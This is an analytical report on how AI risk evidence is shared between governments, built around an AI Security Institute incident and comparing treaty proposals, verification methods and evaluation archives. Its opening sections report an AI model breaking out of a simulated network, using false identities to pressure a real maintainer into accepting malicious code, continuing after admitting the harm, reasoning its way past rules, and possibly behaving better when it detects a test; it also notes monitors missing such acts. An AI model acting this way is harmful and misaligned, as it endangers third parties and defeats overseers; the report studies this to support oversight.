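AISI's case began in late July with a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI allowed internet access and had the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It found that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the simulated network and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The model had used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm.

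AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

The test setup makes these figures hard to interpret. In some runs, AISI misconfigured the instructions, so the task appeared impossible to solve within the rules. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid outside targets, and nobody monitored the runs as they happened. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions, so the mistake can't fully explain its conduct.

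AISI and Anthropic each had an interest in how outsiders explained the incident, because AISI would look worse if the test's design was mostly to blame and Anthropic would look worse if the model was. Other governments therefore had good reason to want both accounts, and preferably a third from someone involved in neither the test nor the model.

### Who held the transcripts

AISI had run the test, so it had the transcripts from the start. Anthropic, which had built the model, had to get them from AISI. Usually, the developer holds the records and decides what an outsider may see.

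The two organisations agreed that a few researchers on each side could analyse the full transcripts, while a larger group could see versions with sensitive details removed. On 23 October AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate analyses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) studied the most serious transcript in depth and then the other eight involving Mythos 5. It called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

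The researchers had discussed their findings with one another, so agreement between their analyses is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had worked independently. AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR for a third review.

### Replaying the incident

A key question was whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the simulation. Its written reasoning often described the maintainer as simulated. In August AISI called the evidence mixed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI then tested the explanation by replaying the incident with different information.

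When an agent works on a long task, software periodically replaces the older part of its record with a summary. AISI took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue from there. A simulator with no internet connection generated the response to each action the model attempted.

The original summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly suggested that real people were simulated. AISI replaced them with neutral wording, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. It tested ten models with 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 replays per model.

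With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When AISI also added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 (12%), though with so few replays the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

AISI also paused the task and questioned the model directly. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Yet it kept attacking when it resumed the task. A simple factual mistake can't explain this, because the model could give the right answer when asked.

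The wording of the question affected the results for other models. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked even though they answered that the attack would harm real people. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. An outsider who saw only one set of answers could easily overstate or understate the problem, much as an analyst with the wrong filter would have missed the seismic signal at GERES.

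Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers. Mythos 5 sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were simulated, although Anthropic had deployed it in June 2026. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue. AISI called this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had put too much reward on finishing tasks, but it could not test that theory because it had no information about the training.

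A separate incident bears on METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic had found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning made them look acceptable. A monitor that relies on that reasoning may miss the actions that are most important to catch.

### Did the newer models improve?

AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. It measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

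| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

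The figure for Opus 4.8 might be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could handle. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the replies it received were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been more likely to realise they were being tested.

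AISI did not attribute the low rates in the table to training. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may not behave well elsewhere. Both explanations could be partly true, but AISI's caution seems justified because the low rates would look the same in either case.

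Anthropic is better placed than outsiders to investigate the effect of training because it knows what it changed between models. Outsiders would need records of those changes, or a test realistic enough that the models did not recognise it as a test.

AISI's measurements also depended partly on Anthropic's technology. AISI ran the simulations with its own version of Petri, a testing tool originally from Anthropic. Claude Opus 5, one of the models under test, simulated the environment and classified the results. There is no evidence that this biased the findings, and such a bias would hardly explain why an Anthropic model came out worst. But another government would reasonably want to classify the same transcripts with a different model, just as a state can run its own software on the shared data under the test-ban treaty.

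### What each check needed

The METR column in this table covers only the October review of misalignment.

| | METR | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Anthropic's internal report | Full transcripts of the incident |
| Model access | None for the review | Eleven models, with cyberattack filters off |
| Test settings | As Anthropic described them | Known first-hand |
| Staff | Three authors | Six authors, plus security and testing teams |
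| Who allowed it | Anthropic | The developers, for use of their models |
| How the developer could limit it | Withhold evidence, redact or veto the review | Withhold a model, its full reasoning or the option to turn filters off |

AISI's work was far more demanding, with about 2,250 replays and 3,300 simulated scenarios. For some of the scenarios with Mythos 5 and Opus 5, it had only summaries of the models' reasoning, so it ran extra scenarios with the full reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues said that access to the reasoning was crucial to understanding the incident at all, although they could not verify that a model's written reasoning accurately explained why it acted.

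Running the tests safely also took a lot of staff time. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several AISI teams, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. AISI could not resume most of its testing until around the end of September. A small state repeating the work would need similar protections, or it might cause its own incident.

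Even an institute with these resources can't count on seeing every new model before its release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). AISI did include the model in its October results, but by then people were already using it. OpenAI, by contrast, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the cyberattack filters off (AISI (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*).

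METR also got access to another set of records by contract. After separate incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during tests, Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let it question employees, who could share confidential information. The first agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides consented.

### What other governments could see

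Other governments could read the public Risk Report and METR's review of it. They could learn from these that the withheld examples had lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring, but they could not examine the examples to judge whether METR was right.

Foreign experts could see more of AISI's evidence. The October report explains the method, gives the edited summary and the results for each model, and lists the bad arguments with AISI's reasons for rejecting them. An expert could disagree with one of those reasons, or decide that asking about harm was a better test than asking whether the maintainer was real.

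The sharing arrangements described in the report gave only AISI, Anthropic and METR access to the full transcripts. The published excerpts had names and other details removed, and AISI had picked many of them for clarity. Another government therefore could not recount the attacks or search for behaviour that AISI had overlooked. If it doubted the 60% figure for Mythos 5, it would have to ask AISI for the transcripts or Anthropic for a version of the model with the filters off, and either could refuse.

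## Who receives AI assessment evidence now, and who would under draft agreements

None of the main AI arrangements would have done much to help another government get the full transcripts of Claude Mythos 5's attacks. They mostly share testing methods and reviews of published research, while developers' own risk reports go to a few regulators.

| Arrangement | What it passes on | Who receives it |
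|---|---|---|
| Network of government testing institutes | Testing methods and experience from joint tests | Ten members; anyone can read the guidance |
| International AI Safety Report | A review of research | Everyone |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Reviews of research | Everyone |
| EU code of practice | Developers' risk reports | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of some risk assessments | The state's emergency office |

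### The network of testing institutes

The nearest AI equivalent to the treaty's monitoring network is a group of government bodies that test models. Governments set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

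*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although it builds some of the world's most capable models. Kenya is the only African member, and there are no Latin American members.

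The network met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities, keep useful logs and make results comparable. Two institutes can get different scores for the same model if they test it with different settings, and the guidance should help governments understand why. But it does not require institutes to give anyone their transcripts.

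Members also test models together. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* lists joint evaluation exercises among the Canadian institute's work with the network. An institute that runs part of a joint test can examine its own transcripts, which is much better than reading another government's summary, but it learns only about the models and tasks in that exercise. Joint tests are more like the CTBTO's preparedness exercises for national data centres than a network that records every event.

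The members also have their own interests. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, said the institute would keep advocating for US interests in the network. This is normal for a government body, but it gives outsiders a reason to want to see the evidence as well as the members' conclusions.

### Deciding whom to trust with the details

In July 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which recommends as much openness as possible. Evaluators should at least state the purpose of a test, the method, the model's settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest.

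In one example from the advice, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If evaluators repeated the test with similar questions, the model could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scored 87% might be no better. A government that received only the two scores could easily favour the second model for no good reason.

The institute also wants evaluators to withhold some information. Test questions about biological weapons, or a working method for getting round a model's safeguards, could help an attacker. Publishing a test can also ruin it, because developers may end up training later models on the answers.

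Its solution is to give different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers. Its examples of recipients that could be trusted with methods of defeating safeguards include the developers and government institutions such as the network's members. A government outside the network might also qualify, but the evaluator would decide. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, a state does not have to convince anyone that it is trustworthy. According to the CTBTO, people often stress that the data belong to the member states.

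Developers have proposed something similar for biological tests. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, divides results into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those that should stay private. Information would reach a wider group only when there was high confidence that sharing it would do no harm. This rule is sensible for instructions that could help someone cause biological harm, but it is a poor way to handle test results that embarrass a developer, because that developer could be the one deciding whether disclosure is harmful.

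Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs*, made an earlier proposal for the two governments with the most to share. The British and American AI safety institutes would share some categories of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Even other members of the network would therefore depend on the two governments' judgement for some of the evidence.

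### Scientific reviews without a right to evidence

Every government can read the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts wrote the second edition, published in 2026, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio oversaw it. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, the edition found that gaps in risk management could lead to harm as AI improves.

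The report helps a small state understand the field, but it reviews existing research, and companies don't have to hand over transcripts for it. If a developer withholds an important test result, the report will probably omit it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also has no power to demand evidence from governments or companies. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appoints its 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation, which gives countries outside the testing network some say over who reviews the science. The members serve as individual experts, and their main task is to summarize existing research each year.

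Daniel Stauffacher of the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva wants to give the panel a larger role. His paper *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) proposes a binding agreement limited to extreme risks, such as loss of control over AI or its use in biological attacks. The agreement would cover a model only if its training used at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations and it had shown abilities well beyond earlier models. The panel would review this threshold regularly.

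The panel could do part of that job with public information, but it would need good test evidence to judge whether a model's abilities were really new. Stauffacher wants common testing methods and incident-reporting formats, which would make such evidence easier to compare. But he mainly wants poorer countries to have access to AI technology, computing power and training, rather than to the records behind risk findings.

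The UN found in 2024 that 118 countries, about three-fifths of its members, belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives. For most of these countries, the two scientific reviews are probably more useful than the network, because they are free to read and countries can use them without testing staff.

### Reports to regulators

Some regulators receive more assessment evidence than the public does. A company that signs the EU's 2025 code of practice agrees to send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on the risks and safeguards of its most advanced models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

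A report to a regulator is still the developer's account of its own model. Neither arrangement gives foreign governments a right to the reports, so a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to rely on what the company or regulator published.

### A draft treaty with two privileged members

The most detailed draft treaty on AI would collect far more evidence but give full access to only two countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, proposed it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe.

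The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A set of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach 10²². Members must declare any group of chips larger than this set and keep it in a monitored facility.

This evidence goes to a Coalition Technical Body. Members update their lists of chips every 90 days. Before a monitored training run, they must also give the body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. The body can ask for copies of the model during and after training and run its own tests.

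Article X then requires the body to give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates". It may not filter or withhold anything from them. The other members get much less:

| Situation | What other members would get |
|---|---|
| The technical body tests a model | It may tell them which tests it ran and give them a summary of the results |
| A member raises a concern about another | "Appropriate information" from the Executive Council |
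| The Executive Council invites a member to its discussions | Relevant sensitive information |
| The body's director thinks disclosure may be needed to reduce the risk of human extinction | Possibly detailed information |

The Executive Council initially consists only of the United States and China, and it decides which other members to invite and what information is appropriate. The draft has no general rule requiring that other members receive the body's data.

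Members would have a few other sources of evidence. A whistleblower could take evidence to any member, not just to the technical body. Every member would also have a representative in the division that decides which AI research to restrict and reviews some of the research. Members could also use their own intelligence, and the draft cites the test-ban treaty as a precedent only on this point.

Access to models is more restricted than access to test results. No member, including the United States and China, can access a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. The two countries could therefore see all the results of a test but might not be able to repeat it.

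The rule against filtering also creates a problem for intelligence sharing. The draft calls for members to give the technical body intelligence from their spies and satellites, and includes protections for their secrets. Suppose Japan discovered a hidden data centre in China. If Japan told the technical body, it would have to pass the information to China. Japan would probably tell the United States privately instead, and the other members might never find out.

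### The reasons for giving two countries more

The main reason for two separate efforts is that neither the United States nor China would be likely to trust an international body to check the other. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on verification based on their own analysis. That analysis also provides a backup if the technical body misses something.

They also argue that the rules should reflect the current balance of power. The two countries lead in AI, so an agreement that left out either one would fail, and together the two could probably persuade nearly all others to join. A small council could react quickly, though it could admit more members later.

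The draft's suggested path to a treaty follows the same order. Early on, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on the purpose, abilities, hardware and location of each of their most important AI systems. Other countries could later disclose information voluntarily, starting with simpler facts such as how many large data centres they have.

These reasons explain why the United States and China would need full access, but not why others should have so little, since China could analyse test results just as thoroughly if Brazil also had a copy.

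### An agency or a set of confidential checks

Other proposals divide the work differently.

| Proposal | Who would hold the evidence | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The technical body, the United States and China | The United States and China |
| Belfield | National regulators, with an international agency checking their systems | The regulators and the agency |
| Baker and colleagues | Mostly its owners, with confidential checks by others | The states checking compliance |

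*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Companies would report to their own governments on large training runs, security and safety tests. The agency would then monitor whether each country's regulatory system met common standards. It could grow out of the network of testing institutes, first running evaluations and later trialling data centre inspections.

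Belfield would let only countries that met the agency's standards import the most advanced chips. That would give governments a strong reason to cooperate, but a country at risk of losing these imports would also have a strong reason to pressure the agency's staff over their findings. The test-ban treaty largely avoids this problem because its data centre in Vienna does not decide who has broken the rules.

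*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the US research organisation RAND, concentrates on how to check whether a rule is being followed without exposing secrets. It describes six sources of evidence: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could provide some assurance if another failed.

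A state might use such methods to confirm that a model had passed an agreed test without getting the model itself. But engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the tools. Baker and colleagues also point out that proving a model scored below some limit does not prove that the limit keeps people safe. Someone must still judge what the score means, as METR had to do with Anthropic's report.

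The study recognises that checks can themselves concentrate information and power. It suggests limiting them to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. National intelligence seems the least helpful of the six sources for a small state, because outsiders would struggle to confirm it.

An earlier paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), compared ten ways to detect secret data centres or forbidden training, including inspections in which officials would read training records. It left the question of how an international institution should share power among countries to future work.

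### A proposal that borrows from the CTBTO

At least one proposal uses the CTBTO as a model for AI. It came out of a two-day event in April 2026, where about 60 arms control specialists and students worked with a database of past treaties. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) used records of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015.

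One study found that countries in two-party treaties nearly always inspected each other. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring. The comparison shows what governments have chosen, but not which method worked best.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI treaty organisation. It would be structured like the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban, and its monitoring would draw on the CTBTO's. A "Global AI Monitoring Network" would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and the use of AI through cloud services, along with measurements that operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and would also visit sites when something unusual appeared or a member requested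 a visit.

Under the proposal, unusual computing activity could also trigger an inspection automatically. This is meant to remove the need for an accuser, because governments in past treaties often avoided accusing a country with a powerful protector. Under the test-ban treaty, a state must request an inspection and win 30 votes. An automatic trigger would be faster and less political, but someone would still have to decide what counts as unusual, and a great power would surely want a say in that decision.

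Andersson Sundén and colleagues admit that the comparison with weapons treaties has limits. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI also changes so fast that inspectors would have to keep revising their methods. Senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for international weapons inspectors.

The proposal adopts the CTBTO's constant monitoring but not its equal-access rule. It mentions sharing information among members to build trust but doesn't specify who would get which data. Its network would also track computing power, not the transcripts and test results behind a risk finding. So a state might learn that a company had trained a huge model but have no way to check a claim that it was safe.

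*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the treaty's monitoring network only as a precedent for rivals developing verification tools together. It also cites a 1988 experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic methods for checking a limit on the size of nuclear tests. Neither proposal would give all members an equal right to AI test evidence.

### The case for a small circle

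The best argument for restricted sharing is that the evidence itself can be dangerous. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because the access that reassures a rival can also show it where to attack. An article in War on the Rocks applies their argument to AI. An attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets, and a transcript might show how to get past a model's safeguards.

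More recipients also mean more chances of a leak. Suppose that each government has a 1% chance of leaking a secret file in a given year, and that leaks are independent. With two governments, the chance of at least one leak is about 2%. With 180, it is:

1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 84%

The 1% figure is only an illustration, but it shows why instructions for making a model write malicious code should not go to every government. The argument is much weaker for a summary of results, since a leaked summary would do little harm.

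Protecting secrets is also a strange reason to favour the United States and China. Each is the rival most able to exploit the other's secrets, yet the draft by Scher and colleagues would let both see everything the technical body holds. Smaller states might be more careless with secrets, but few could use American or Chinese training code to challenge the leaders.

Decisions also need to be fast, because an illegal training run could finish while diplomats argued. But a country can receive evidence without voting on it. Under the test-ban treaty, every member gets the data, while a council of 51 decides on inspections. An AI agreement could likewise have a tiny council and still send test results to every member.

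### Trusting two judges

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, other members would have to trust the United States and China, the two countries with the most to hide. These two would appoint the head of the technical body, could dismiss that person, and would pay for the regular budget. Either could veto the body's decisions.

China and the United States could also each block inspections on their own territory, because any member may ask for an inspection but the council must approve it by consensus. The council would presumably need consensus to decide that someone has broken the agreement, too. In the test-ban treaty's council, an accused great power would need at least 21 other members to join it in blocking an inspection.

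Rivalry would provide some protection, since each country would look for cheating by the other. It would provide less if both wanted to hide the same thing, such as a finding that a profitable model is dangerous, which might force their companies to stop using it. The two countries could also agree to accuse a smaller country, which would not be entitled to see all the evidence against it.

As a last resort, the draft allows a member to sabotage or bomb another country's AI facilities if there is credible evidence of a dangerous project. The attacker must publicly explain the attack's purpose and targets, and the council reviews it. Other members agree not to retaliate if the attack meets the draft's conditions, though they may have no independent way to check the evidence.

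*Who watches the watchers*, an essay on past arms control agreements, found that as the burden on states grew, the power to monitor them usually grew too, while their ability to challenge a finding lagged behind. The draft has the same weakness, because it gives an accused member five days to explain itself but no right to see the full file.

In the disputes over Novaya Zemlya and Lop Nur, Norway's experts could test a great power's claim because they had the recordings. If the United States and China disagreed about an AI model under the draft treaty, Norway might have only a summary, which the technical body would not be required to send.

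## What a shared AI assessment data pool could and could not check

The assessment data pool described here is hypothetical. It applies the test-ban treaty's equal-access rule to the evidence behind AI risk findings. A developer that published a finding would send the pool its test records, and every member state could use them on the same terms. The pool's staff would store, index and process the records but would not say whether a model was safe.

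### What the pool would hold

A test score is no use for checking a finding unless the evidence comes with it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a full test record into what the agent received, what it did step by step, and what it submitted and how the grader judged it. For a risk finding, the pool would need:

- the exact model version and any hidden instructions from the developer
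- the prompts, the tools, and the time and computing power allowed
- the full transcript, including the model's written reasoning and any error messages
- the scoring rules and the scorer's decision on each run
- runs that crashed, ran out of time or ended up in the developer's bin
- logs of incidents outside tests

Error messages and failed runs matter because a model can look harmless when its tools are broken. Kirgis and colleagues report that errors in using tools can account for more than half of failed tasks.

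Most of the IDC's functions have a plausible counterpart.

| What the IDC does | What the pool would do |
|---|---|
| Receives signed recordings from stations | Receive transcripts signed by the computer that ran the test |
| Stores all the data | Keep every record, and add corrections without deleting the original |
| Matches signals to events and lists them | Link transcripts from the same test, and list tests and incidents |
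| Screens out events consistent with earthquakes | Scan for runs that show no sign of a dangerous act and set them aside |
| Has analysts review the automatic lists | Have staff read the flagged runs and a random sample of the others |
| Runs a state's own software on request | Run a state's own scoring program on request |
| Gives national data centres software and training | Give national AI teams software and training |
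| Leaves the verdict to governments | Leave the verdict to governments |

### A thousand clean trials

Suppose a developer runs a test 1,000 times and reports that its model never did anything dangerous. This doesn't show that the risk is zero. If the chance of a dangerous act in each trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

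(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

The bound is therefore about 0.3%, or one dangerous act in about 330 trials. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean trials, gives nearly the same answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends that developers publish such bounds instead of just reporting that they saw no harm.

A small state with the transcripts could rescore the runs. If its analysts decided that three of them contained a dangerous act, the upper bound would rise to about 0.8%. The developer might disagree, but both sides could examine the same three transcripts.

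The state could also check whether the trials were really independent. The developer may have run 100 scenarios ten times each, and runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number of trials = number of trials ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 526 independent trials, and the bound rises to roughly 0.6%. If all ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result, the effective number of trials would be 100 and the bound would be 3%. The correction is approximate, but it shows that the same result of "no harm in 1,000 trials" could support bounds that differ by a factor of ten.

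Published reports often leave out the figures needed for this. Kaur cites the document Anthropic published with an earlier model, Claude 2. Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, but it had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. An outsider can't work out from the document how often a user would get a harmful response, but could do so by counting the harmful responses in the transcripts.

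### The 200 missing trials

Suppose the developer shares only 800 of the 1,000 trials, all clean. If a computer fault had destroyed the other 200 at random, the shared trials would still support a bound of about 0.4%. But if the developer chose which ones to leave out, all 200 could be failures. The model would then have done something dangerous in 20% of the trials, and no analysis of the other 800 could rule that out.

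The state might not even know that the 200 trials existed. To prevent this, the developer could register every run before starting it by sending the pool a run number, the time, and a hash of the model and of the test. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The pool would publish the entry at once, and the developer would later have to supply a transcript or explain why there was none. If 1,000 entries led to 800 transcripts, every member would see the gap, just as it would if a monitoring station stopped sending data. Members could count the missing runs as failures until the developer produced the transcripts.

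Registration would also expose a developer that kept testing until it got the result it wanted. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that one leading AI company tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, then published the best score. Suppose 27 versions of a model each had a true failure rate of 0.3%. Each would have a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, but the chance that at least one did would be about 75%.

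Developers could register their scoring rules and what each possible result would mean at the same time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Few developers or researchers seem to pre-register. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes the practice as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. It also found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists a registration protocol for AI evaluations, PREP-eval, as forthcoming.

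But a developer could run trials in secret and register a test only when it knew the model would pass. Baker and colleagues treat checking declared activity and ruling out undeclared activity as separate problems, and their methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. A safety test can be much smaller. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 agent tests for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. A power meter would not reveal 200 hidden trials of that size. Finding them would probably depend on a whistleblower, so the pool would need to protect whistleblowers and penalise developers that hid runs.

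### What open archives have shown

Researchers already publish test records, and reading them has changed results. Kapoor and colleagues put the logs of all their runs online, covering nine models and nine sets of tasks. Some agents had looked up the answers on the internet instead of doing the work. One test simulates an airline's customer service desk, and its official software included real test questions among the examples it showed the model. The researchers discovered this after paying for those runs, and they dropped the results.

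Kirgis and colleagues later studied the logs of 13 models on the same airline test and found mistakes in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the answer marked correct broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks a model could be relied on to complete five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

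The check wasn't fully independent, because some of the researchers had also worked on the original archive. But they learned afterwards that another team had already found many of the same mistakes. Errors in this direction would be especially worrying in a test of dangerous abilities, because they could make a capable model look harmless.

The nearest thing to a shared pool is a public database described in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Each entry can record whether the developer or somebody else ran the test. Maintainers correct errors openly and never overwrite an accepted entry, so contradictory results stay side by side. One model, LLaMA 65B, scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same test because the testers used different software.

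The database is voluntary, and contributors can leave out details. Transcripts are optional, and 98% of entries don't include the name of the service that ran the model. An assessment pool would have to make such details compulsory.

Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 tests and compared the scores with the official records answer by answer. In one case, the official record contained blank answers, which had scored zero, while the new run produced real ones. In another, the two runs used different questions even though they followed the same recipe. The total scores alone would have shown that the runs differed, but not why.

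Smaller archives show how to make a result easy to recalculate. *Agent Island* (2026) comes with 999 logs of games between models, a list of exactly which games count, and the code that computes the rankings. For *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi et al. (2026) released every request to the AI judges and every reply, so that others can replay the scoring. All these archives depend on people who wanted to share their records, so none shows that a developer would hand over a run that made its model look dangerous.

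### Proving where a record came from

Unlike an explosion, an AI test leaves no trace that outsiders can record. The outside methods that Wasil and colleagues compared, such as satellite images and electricity monitoring, could reveal only a data centre or a large training run, not what a model did in a test. The pool would therefore rely on records made by the company being assessed, which could edit a transcript or secretly test a safer model instead.

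Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running tests inside a secure enclave. This is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties who distrust each other could use one:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
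2. The enclave starts, computes a hash of the software it is running and signs it with the secret key.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect.
4. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

In a pilot reported in November 2026, Trask and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, this way. One set of confidential questions came through AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and another from Singapore's AI safety institute. The pilot was designed to keep Google from seeing the questions and the evaluators from seeing the model itself. This let Singapore, a small state, test a proprietary model with its own questions without having to show them to the developer.

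The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. Some of its code was too hard to convert into a form that outsiders could check, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's report. The test ran on a single chip, but the largest models need many chips working together.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a public log, where the enclave publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. A user can later check that the model answering their questions is the one that earned the score, which would stop a developer from testing one model and selling another. The prototype produced fewer than two words or word fragments a second, compared with about 200 on an ordinary AI chip. Newer hardware has largely fixed this slowness. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%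 and say legal agreements and code review now take most of the effort.

Trusting an enclave requires trusting its chip. The chip's manufacturer could defeat the protection by colluding with the company running the computer. The main manufacturers are American, so a government that distrusts the US government might reject the evidence. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that current chips could resist an attack by a well-funded state.

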